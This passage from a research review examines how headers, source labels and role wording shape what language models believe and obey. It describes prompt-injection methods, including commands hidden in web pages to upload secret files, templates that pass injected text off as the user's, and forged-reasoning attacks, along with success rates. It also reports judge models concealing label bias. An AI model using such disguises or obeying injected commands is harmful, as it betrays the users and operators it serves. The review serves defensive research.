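| Five fixed tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The model given two-digit quality scores and the model given web addresses both caught up with conventional training after 60 billion tokens. The model given freely written topics and formats caught up after 80 billion. Quality and format labels can therefore help if they are detailed enough, but the improvements are only about half a point. Because each page's topic and format appeared together, the experiment can't isolate the contribution of format.

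In a web address, the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, is a clue to the page's source and quality, while the rest often summarizes its topic. The domain alone raised the average to 47.2 percent and the rest alone raised it to 46.9, both less than the full address did. Most of the models' attention went to the opening "https://", which is the same on nearly every page and gave no benefit by itself. Attention is therefore a poor guide to which part of a header a model learns from.

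The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal representations to predict a page's educational quality, its topic, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Accuracy was lowest for the conventionally trained model on all three tasks. Models trained with web addresses did particularly well on quality and authorship. Quality here means educational value as estimated by another model, not truth, and a model can represent quality without giving more weight to claims from high-quality pages. None of the probes tested for genre.

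The five meaningless tokens in the table were identical on every page, so they carried no information about the source. Even so, the model learned to attend to them differently on documents of high, medium and low quality. The researchers found no equally clear difference by topic or format. This suggests that a model can pick up quality from the text without a label, but it doesn't offer similar evidence for genre.

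### Imitating a source

When a model has been trained with labels, its output depends on the label above the prompt. Without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model answered 54.7 percent of commonsense questions correctly. Its score rose to 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, above the prompt, and fell to 53.6 percent with 4chan's. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, also helped on a test of common knowledge. Such addresses barely changed the conventionally trained model's scores on the standard tests, but that model produced less toxic text under Wikipedia's address. Ordinary pretraining text contains many web addresses, so a model can learn something about sources even when nobody adds labels.

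Topic and format labels steered the output well, although the coarse versions hadn't sped up training. To strengthen a label's influence, Fan and colleagues calculated the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{none}})$$

Here *z*<sub>none</sub> and *z*<sub>label</sub> are the scores without and with the label, and *γ* sets the label's strength. A value of one applies the label normally, and higher values amplify it. When a model continued the sentence "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, with *γ* at four, it wrote that he wore too much jewelry.

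The model had learned what a fashion blog tends to contain, and it produced similar text. Imitating a source is different from accepting its claims. A model could write an excellent conspiracy newsletter when given the right web address and still give the newsletter's claims no weight when answering questions. Similarly, if a model answers questions better when given a trivia site's address, that doesn't show it would accept a false claim because it appeared on that site.

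Some developers now use labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model of the same name, trained on documents with headers giving their content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the headers as well as the documents. After that, the developers kept the headers but stopped training the model to predict them. They assume the model had learned to use the headers by then, and they report no comparison with a model trained without them. Labels such as "code" and "book" are also coarse, and Fan and colleagues found no benefit from coarse labels.

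### From labels to belief and obedience

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), a label directly affects what a model accepts as true. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims. They put each document's central claim before the document, in a tag named "facts". They also included some true claims so the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put a new false claim in the same tag in the system prompt and asked the model questions that depended on that claim.

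The original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt in 9 percent of its answers. After training on 100 claims, the figure was 65 percent, and after 10,000 it was 86 percent. The trained model would invent supporting details and dismiss the truth as outdated, but it gave up the claim more readily when users pushed back than a model trained on documents about that claim alone. After a further round of training rewarded the model for using the claims without mentioning the tag, the effect extended to new claims written as news articles and policy documents. This is one of the few results that involve policy documents, but it only covers whether the model treated their claims as true and doesn't show whether it would follow their rules.

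The experiment also shows how easily compliance can be mistaken for belief. Before the further training, the model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something and then reasoned from it. Sutradhar and Roger interpret this as the model treating the claim as an instruction instead of as knowledge. The further training made such remarks rarer, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that rewarding a model for not citing the tag makes a measure that depends on citations harder to trust.

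A header can therefore change what a model learns or accepts if, in training, it predicted something useful about the text below it. None of these experiments tested whether a model would carry out a command under an official-looking header, and none tested license notices, configuration files or docstrings. The same kind of learning could in principle extend to commands, but the header would have to predict that someone follows the instructions below it. For example, "Official security policy" would need to appear in training mostly where someone then did what the page required. Predicting accurate text wouldn't be enough, because an accurate page may contain no instructions, or instructions meant for somebody else.

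## Which sources models believe when they answer

A label on a web page can change what a model learns from the page in training. Labels can also affect how a trained model treats a claim in its prompt. An assistant that searches the web often retrieves pages that disagree, and it still has to answer. It has a source preference if it favors a claim more when the claim is attributed to one source than to another.

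### Identical tables from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preferences in 13 open-weight, post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts by copying descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects and changing one detail in each copy. In one pair, two tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth, which is October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other. The models had no earlier knowledge of Sarah Kim, and the tables left no room for differences in writing style.

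Schuster and colleagues invented the sources as well, including government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals. A model can't know the track record of an invented source, so it can rely only on the kind of source the name suggests. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether models trust some kinds of source more than others, although the models never saw a document written like a registry entry or a newspaper article.

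Each prompt asked for the disputed detail and offered two answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave each letter and rescaled the two to add up to one. They did this first without naming any sources and then with a source above each table, and defined the source preference as the difference:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Here *C* is the prompt without sources, *C′* is the same prompt with them, and *P*(A) is the rescaled probability of the answer from table A. Suppose a model gives that answer a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 0.75 when a civil registry is named above table A and a social media user above table B. The score is the difference, 0.15, or 15 points in favor of the registry. The researchers also run the prompt with the tables in the opposite order. If the model favors whichever table comes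 first, the probability of the registry's answer might now start at 0.45 and rise to 0.55, which gives a score of 10 points and an average of 12.5 across the two orders. Subtracting the starting probability keeps a preference for the first table from counting as trust in the registry.

The score measures only how far a source shifts the model toward its claim. A source that raises its claim from 0.20 to 0.35 also scores 15 points, even though the model still chooses the other claim.

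Every model favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Among sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from zero (no agreement) to one (identical rankings). The overall order stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer symbols, reworded the instruction, or stopped mentioning sources in it.

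Models can agree on how to rank sources without strongly preferring one over another. Naming a government agency as a table's source raised the preference of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for that table by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. Part of the larger figure may come from the words "No source available", which read a little like a warning. The models' preference for tables with a source weakened when the researchers removed both those words and the instruction's mention of sources.

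All the models also leaned toward newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favoring big numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

A forced choice might produce preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise show, so Schuster and colleagues added a third answer, "Can't be answered". Without sources, this is the right answer because nothing in the tables favors either version. Seven models gave it less than 4 percent of the probability, with or without sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4 percent without sources, the highest figure, and 45.8 percent with them. With the third answer available, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before.

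### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then gave models one date of birth from a government agency and a different one from two social media users, who each supplied it in a table. Every model favored the users' date over the agency's, and the preference score moved by 33.9 points on average.

Two further arrangements suggest that the models were mostly responding to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, even though a second witness is a sensible reason to change one's mind. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the models kept favoring the agency, and the score moved by only 6.2 points. When they showed one user's table twice, under the same name, every model favored the user, and the score moved by 30.0 points. People show a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement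 as more accurate if they have seen it before.

Repetition even helped claims with no source. When these claims appeared twice, they mostly beat claims with a source. A search system that retrieves several copies of the same post could therefore give it more weight than an official record, without anyone intending this. The researchers instructed the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model worked better.

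### Real outlets, journals and shops

Real sources have reputations, which a model may have absorbed from its training data. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models choose between news outlets, research venues and online shops. Each model received two versions of the same news story or research abstract, with the same meaning but different wording, each attributed to a different source. The model then chose which article to publish or which paper to put on a reading list. For shops, it chose between offers of equivalent products on two platforms. A source's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it wins, so a model that ignored sources would give each about 50 percent. These choices are about quality, and they don't show that a model believes one outlet's facts over another's.

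The same name could help in one setting and hurt in another. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19 percent when they were about computer vision. That drop is reasonable, since a medical journal has little expertise in computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97 percent for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. Other choices are harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference when the papers were about computational linguistics.

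Models' preference for a source sometimes weakened when the prompt gave its handle or web address instead of its name. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53 percent when the prompt gave its X handle, @apfactcheck, and in 51 percent with the address of its X page. For many other outlets, a handle or web address that resembled the name worked about as well as the name. Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by creating an account that looks like a trusted outlet's. They tested the outlets' real handles, so their results don't show how well a fake one would work.

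Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with three articles per event: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models still chose largely by name, often selecting right-leaning articles that appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

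The researchers then told the models to set aside their preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article. This did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Other prompts did change the models' choices. When asked to choose an Amazon seller by price, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. It may be easier for a model to apply a criterion named in the prompt than to ignore one that already affects its choices.

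### Stated and actual preferences

What a model says about which sources it trusts is a poor guide to what it does. Khan and colleagues asked models to rank pairs of sources directly and compared the results with the models' choices between articles or products. The table shows the standard deviation of the sources' scores in percentage points. Zero means that the model treated all sources alike, and a model that always followed one fixed ranking would reach about 29.

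| Model | News outlets, asked directly | News outlets, choosing articles | Shops, asked directly | Shops, choosing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 |

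When asked directly to compare news outlets, most of these models gave answers close to a fixed ranking. The outlet's name had less influence when they chose between articles. Ministral 8B ranked shops very consistently when asked, but the shop had almost no effect on which products it chose. Some of this difference is expected, because a direct question contains only the two names, while an article or product gives the model other information to use.

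A model's stated preference can also be the opposite of the one it acts on. GPT-4.1 Mini favored accounts with fewer followers when asked, but accounts with more followers when choosing articles. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, covering 13 models and 15 contrasts such as newspapers against individuals. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38 cases, it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but did the reverse when asked. The models also agreed more in their stated preferences (Kendall's W of 0.77) than in their behavior (0.59). Someone who only asked models which sources they trust would therefore tend to overestimate how strong their preferences are and how much the models agree.

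### Whether pretraining explains the ranking

Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences ranked sources similarly, and they suggest that overlapping web data could be the reason. This agreement fits the idea that source preferences come from pretraining. But post-training could also produce it, because developers use similar post-training methods and some train their models on other models' answers.

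Khan and colleagues looked in the training data for a simple explanation of how the models ranked news outlets. In ten large collections of pretraining text, they counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't predict the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

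This rules out only a crude form of the pretraining explanation. A document that accuses an outlet of violating journalistic standards adds to the count just as one that praises it does. The counts also don't measure how often a source agrees with other documents, which is the subject of Li and colleagues' hypothesis. The researchers had no access to the models' training data and assumed that it overlaps with the public collections they searched.

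Better evidence that post-training matters comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, which share a base model and therefore the same pretraining. Meta trained the first to follow instructions, while DeepSeek trained the second on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. When the models chose between news articles, the spread of scores was 19.0 points for Meta's version and 4.1 for DeepSeek's. For research venues, the order reversed, with 6.9 points for Meta's version and 10.8 for DeepSeek's. So one kind of post-training doesn't simply weaken every source preference more than the other does.

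This comparison shows that post-training can change source preferences, but not what those preferences were beforehand, because neither Khan and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues tested the base model. Pretraining may have supplied the associations with different sources, and post-training may have determined how much those associations influence a choice. The results are also consistent with post-training having created much of the preference.

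### Writing style, references and official documents

A text can also look credible without naming a trusted source. In an early test of this, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave models two passages at a time, one for each side, without their web addresses. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's yes-or-no answer agreed with it.

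Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Starting a passage with "The following text is about the question" and the question itself raised the win rate substantially. Relevance, which could also explain why an agent follows a README, mattered more here than signs of credibility. They also asked models to rate how convincing single passages were, and the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. The models were LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and others of that generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

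A 2026 study of medical misinformation by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, points the other way. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the study's 20 models accepted false claims 46.1 percent of the time in hospital discharge notes, but only 8.9 percent of the time in material from Reddit. Discharge notes are official documents with a recognizable form, so this looks like strong evidence that models defer to genre.

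However, the two kinds of text contained different claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* explains that the researchers added one invented recommendation to each real discharge note, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. The Reddit material consisted of common health myths. A model has probably read many refutations of a common myth, but none of a newly invented recommendation. The discharge note also surrounds the false recommendation with genuine medical details. Because of these differences, the comparison can't establish the conclusion of Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct, though he may be right.

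The study's added endorsements are better evidence because they changed the wording around a claim. Models accepted a claim more often when an added sentence said that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when the sentence said that many people supported it. Neither this study nor the experiments with named sources tested licenses, policy pages or docstrings.

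Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested whether academic citations affect seven models' answers. They attached real or fabricated citations to true and false claims from science, medicine, law and general knowledge, and measured how often each model answered incorrectly. Averaged over true and false claims, any citation raised the error rate. Fabricated citations on true claims raised it most, by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points compared with true claims without citations.

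The results don't fit the researchers' description of this as yielding to authority very well. A model that deferred to citations would make more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones, but none of the seven models did so when given fabricated citations. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Mini made fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones, as if the citation made them more likely to reject whatever claim it accompanied. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both. The model that graded the answers could also see details of the citation, so it may have marked some answers wrong for accepting an invented source, even when they got the claim right.

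Khurana and colleagues found that a journal's prestige made no consistent difference, whereas Khan and colleagues found that a journal's name could decide which paper a model chose. The tasks may explain the contrast, because Khan and colleagues had models compare two papers that differed mainly in venue, while Khurana and colleagues had them judge one claim at a time, so the models could draw on what they had learned in training. The position of the citation mattered more than prestige. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six.

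### Models as judges

Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and signs of authority can bias the grades. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labeled pairs of answers by their supposed origin, swapped the labels, and measured how the verdicts changed. The judges most favored answers labeled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and finally those of unknown origin. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer checking those reasons for bias would miss most of it. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied an endorser's expertise over four levels in scientific, legal and medical tasks, and also found a hierarchy in how much models deferred.

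Tests with fake references can be harder to interpret. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds invented studies and academic jargon to wrong answers, and rewrites correct answers to sound casual or hesitant. If a judge picks the wrong answer, either change could be responsible. *Belief in Authority* (2026) argues that earlier tests that inserted fake references or expert information were unrealistic.

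*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) instead analyzes existing comparisons between answers with citations. All four judging models favored answers with more diverse citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than human judges showed. More citations didn't reliably help, and one model, Skywork, clearly favored answers with fewer. The models couldn't look up the cited works to check whether they supported the answer.

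A judge may be swayed by a supposed expert's opinion even when it can inspect the evidence itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judging agents examined the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied correctly. One of them had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert. It gave the migration a score of 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

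## How wording makes text pass for an instruction

Trust in a source affects which claims a model believes. Whether the model follows an instruction should depend on the role label, because the instruction hierarchy gives a command in tool output no authority of its own. Ye and colleagues argue that the label matters less than developers intend. They attribute this to role confusion, in which models infer who is speaking mostly from how a text sounds, so a command in a web page can gain a user's authority in practice by sounding like a user.

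Role confusion would help to explain why models do well on fixed tests of prompt injection but badly against persistent human attackers. A model may resist a hidden command because it recognizes that the command comes from a web page, which has no authority to give one. This defense works however the attacker phrases the command. But a model may also resist because the command resembles attacks from its training, and then a new phrasing can succeed. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on this kind of memorization.

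### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activations to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data because the wording of a message usually matches its label. User messages tend to be questions and requests, and a model's reasoning tends to be terse notes. A probe trained on them could learn to recognize questions and appear to have learned to recognize the user label.

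The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, labeled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The phrase "Beginners BBQ Class!", for example, would appear once as something the user typed and once as something a tool returned. They ran the model on every copy and recorded its activations at each token of the passage, leaving out the label's tokens. Since the five copies have the same words, a consistent difference between their activations must come from the label. In some models, assistant text can only follow a block of reasoning, so they padded the other copies with random text to keep the positions comparable.

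They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the label from the activations at a single token:

$$P_\ell(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r}\cdot h + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'}\exp(w_{\ell,r'}\cdot h + b_{\ell,r'})}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the token, and *w*<sub>ℓ,r</sub> and *b*<sub>ℓ,r</sub> are the weights the probe learned for role *r* at layer *ℓ*. The result is a probability for each role, and these add up to one. A token's user score and reasoning score are its probabilities for those two roles. Most of the published results come from a middle layer.

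These scores are the probe's probabilities and don't directly measure the model's confidence. The probe has no "none of these" option, so its probabilities for the roles add up to 100 percent even when a text has no label.

### Wording against labels

For the first test, Ye and colleagues used a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They scored it with its correct labels, with no labels, and with a user label around the whole conversation. The table shows, in percent, how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role.

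| Labels | Reasoning | User messages | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| None | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| Everything labeled as user | 85 | 82 | 92 |

The first row shows only that the probes work on real dialogue, because the labels and the wording still agree. In the second row, the reasoning score hardly changed, though it should have dropped sharply if it depended on the label. In the third row, the label and the wording conflict, and the scores follow the wording. Reasoning text labeled as coming from the user had a user score of only 2 percent.

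Probes respond to wording even though they are trained only on labels. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that a reasoning label and reasoning-like wording both shift the model's activations in the same direction. The probe learns that direction from the labels, and wording pushes the activations further along it.

One conversation about tomatoes is little evidence, so they repeated the test on 200 conversations with four models. They put a tool label around each whole conversation, which resembles what happens when an agent opens a web page containing a command that reads like a user's. The table gives the user score for user messages and the assistant score for replies, in percent.

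| Model | User messages, correct label | User messages, tool label | Replies, correct label | Replies, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

Under a tool label, the user score stayed between 76 and 88 percent. It would have been close to zero if the label alone determined it. The label still lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points and raised the tool score to between 9 and 20 percent. Ye and colleagues' numbers suggest a weak boundary between roles, although they write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Some defenses try to strengthen this boundary by marking roles more clearly.

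For the system role, position seems to matter more than wording. When Ye and colleagues inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly labeled, at the hundredth token of a jumbled conversation, the prompt had a system score of only 5 percent. Unlabeled text at the very start scored close to 100 percent. *IHDec* (2026), however, measured how strongly each role influences a model's first word of output. Moving the system prompt to the end didn't change the pattern, so influence depended on the role and not on which text came last. Both results can hold because Ye and colleagues' probes measure internal activations, while *IHDec* measures effects on the output.

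### Statements about who wrote a text

A probe score matters for practical authority only if it is related to what the model does. To test this, Ye and colleagues reused their attack in which a web page hides a command to upload a file of secrets. Users have no uniform style to imitate, so the researchers kept the command the same and wrote 212 templates to surround it. Some templates stated plainly that the text that followed came from the user or a tool. Others imitated the chat formatting of other models, and 30 gave no information about the role.

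The user score comes only from the words of the command. Of all the templates, 24 percent attributed the command to the user, but every template in the top 5 percent by user score did. A statement about who wrote a text can therefore change how the model represents the text that follows, even though anyone can write such a statement.

The researchers then made 1,000 attempts on an agent running gpt-oss-20b, combining the templates at random with ten Wikipedia articles. They grouped the attempts by user score. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts in the lowest group and 70 percent in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

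Templates that name the user might make better attacks regardless of their effect on the user score. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from several variables at once. With the declared role held constant, the coefficient for the user score was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so an increase of ten percentage points in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. All the attempts used the same command and the same small model, so they were less varied than their number suggests, but the relationship is strong.

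The scores also predicted failures that involved no disguise. In 160 prompts, the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, and the researchers used the ratio of system score to user score to predict which one the model would follow. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.74. This is the probability that a random prompt where the model followed the system message has a higher ratio than a random prompt where it followed the user, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on prompt length reached only 0.59.

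### Recognizing the source and obeying anyway

A model might correctly identify that a command comes from a web page and still follow it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on behavior couldn't distinguish this from role confusion, because both lead to the same output. They consider their probes evidence that the failure is in perception. Several other studies, however, suggest that models often have the relevant information but don't act on it.

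Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect an injected command in an agent's latest tool result, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They tested eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from their training data.

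Many of the models obeyed injected commands anyway. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the probe for Qwen3-8B had correctly detected an injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that in 47.0 percent of these turns, the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9 percent, the reasoning didn't discuss the risk.

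A probe could detect an injection without recognizing its role, for example by responding to a suspicious request for passwords wherever it appeared. But Dong and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with statements about their input. Qwen3-8B's agreement with "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" predicted injections with an AUROC of 0.947. This suggests that the model hadn't fully mistaken the command for a user's message, since it then shouldn't have located the command in tool output. However, the statement may have prompted the model to check something it would otherwise have ignored, so the result doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses an action.

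*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used user messages whose wording presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as data. The researchers trained a probe on prompts in which quotation marks went with one of the two uses, then tested it on prompts with the pattern reversed. The probe still separated requests from data with an AUROC of about 0.92 in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so these models don't go by quotation marks alone. However, the experiment didn't test conflicts between a chat label and the wording, which is where role confusion should appear.

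Models can also fail after reasoning correctly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides failures of the hierarchy into three kinds: missing a relevant instruction, ranking the instructions wrongly, and ranking them correctly but still giving a response that breaks the rule. In one example, the system message forbade the model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that it must not include the access code, but still included it in its response.

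On safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were mostly in the response, while Qwen3.6-35B's were mostly in ranking the instructions. When the researchers put more conversation between two conflicting instructions about format, Qwen increasingly missed the earlier one. Most of these conflicts were between a system message and an ordinary user message, and many involved no disguise. Role confusion is therefore unlikely to explain every failure of the hierarchy, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer.

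In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that affect whether a model complies. While a model was obeying an injection, they replaced its activations at one layer with the average from cases where it had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this made little difference up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from complying in about nine cases out of ten. A probe could tell attacks from harmless text at every layer, including the first, so the model had information about the attack long before the layers where changing its activations changed its behavior.

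This result is mostly about attacks typed by the user. For commands hidden in retrieved documents, the replacement worked in at most 43.3 percent of cases, and random activations of the same size worked just as often. Wen and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about the kind of injection for which document genre matters most.

Labels can also affect behavior when the wording doesn't change. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed identical text in different roles and found that the role changed how readily models pointed out errors. This finding doesn't fit a strict version of role confusion, in which the label has no effect, but a weaker version can explain it. In the weaker version, wording has more influence than the label on how a model represents a text's source, and other parts of the model also use the label.

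### Whether the probe measures a cause

The user score might predict success without causing it, as a thermometer reading predicts illness. The most detailed criticism of this kind concerns another of Ye and colleagues' experiments, which tested an attack that passes off forged reasoning as the model's own. The attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time across six models. They report that leading closed models now mostly resist it.

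Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments in 2026 with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction as the originals. Mogford then shifted the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. The reasoning score changed, but the attack worked about as often as before.

Mogford also ran a control that pushed the activations along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance. This had little effect either, so the method may have been too weak to change behavior at all. The earlier result therefore doesn't establish that the score is only an indicator of compliance and not a cause. A stronger intervention replaced the activations of a successful attack with those from a reworded version that usually failed. The success rate fell from 75 to 25 percent, but random changes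 of the same size lowered it just as much.

Mogford did not determine whether the reasoning score reflects a cause of successful attacks or only correlates with success, but two observations favor the second explanation. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between the two wordings lay outside the directions that the role probes measure. And when Mogford compared only attacks in the same style, the reasoning score no longer predicted which would succeed. These tests covered 16 harmful questions and one model, so they are suggestive at most.

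Ye, who comments on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, largely accepted the findings about the probe. Ye wrote that the probe's direction measures the model's role representation, and that changing a measurement needn't change what it measures. Early attempts to steer the model along this direction had looked promising but weren't robust. Ye thinks the experiment with 212 templates best supports the paper's claim that role confusion causes injections to succeed.

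The argument uses a method from economics for studying causes that researchers can't control directly. The researchers keep the command fixed and change only the template. They measure the user score before the model writes anything, so a successful attack can't have caused a high score. A third factor could have caused both the score and the success, but it would have to change with the real role labels when the content is constant, respond to false statements about the author, and affect compliance. Ye argues that any such factor is either the perceived role or part of it.

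The argument is good, but it assumes that a template affects compliance only through the perceived role. The regression casts some doubt on this, because even at the same user score, templates that named the user succeeded more often than those that named the assistant. The probe may measure the role imperfectly, or the template may also affect compliance in another way, such as by making the command look like part of the task. Post-training also teaches models to follow user messages, so the user label indicates both who is speaking and whether to comply. A probe trained on that label could be measuring either, which makes it hard to separate role confusion from the rival explanation.

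Gupta and Tembey found independent evidence that role scores are related to whether an attack succeeds. They adapted the probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B and measured how much injected text resembled a system message. On Qwen, the score separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.631 for failed attacks. On Gemma, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757. A probe trained to detect injections did better on the failed attacks, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy for both the probe and the model to recognize.

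Some attacks in this test included a sentence presenting the command as authoritative, which could have raised both the system score and the success rate. But these made up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, where the gap was larger. The score that best identified successful attacks measured how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task, and didn't involve roles. It reached 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

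### From conversation roles to kinds of document

Ye and colleagues' probes cover five conversation roles in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. None of these studies compared licenses, policy pages or docstrings. All three reach an agent under the same role label, tool output, so the label can't explain why the agent obeys one and ignores another. The difference would have to come from cues such as wording, layout and filename.

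Role confusion suggests that a genre could have practical authority to the extent that its wording sounds like a user or a system message. "Run the tests before you commit" in a README sounds much like a user's request, while "Returns the number of open files" in a docstring doesn't. A policy page that lists what employees must do may resemble a system message. Researchers could test these predictions by adapting the probes to genre.

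Among the 212 templates, one of the lowest user scores went to a command inside a JSON record, a format common in configuration and data files. The record was also labeled as a tool call, so the low score could reflect either that label or a tendency for data formats to reduce a command's authority.

The comparison between roles and genres is limited because genre could legitimately help an agent decide whether to act on a text, whereas a false statement about who wrote the text should never help. An agent that represents every role perfectly would know that a README is tool output, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the build steps. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which someone asks when a company will release its next model. The email is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it contains a request that the agent has to consider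 if the user wants it to answer new emails.

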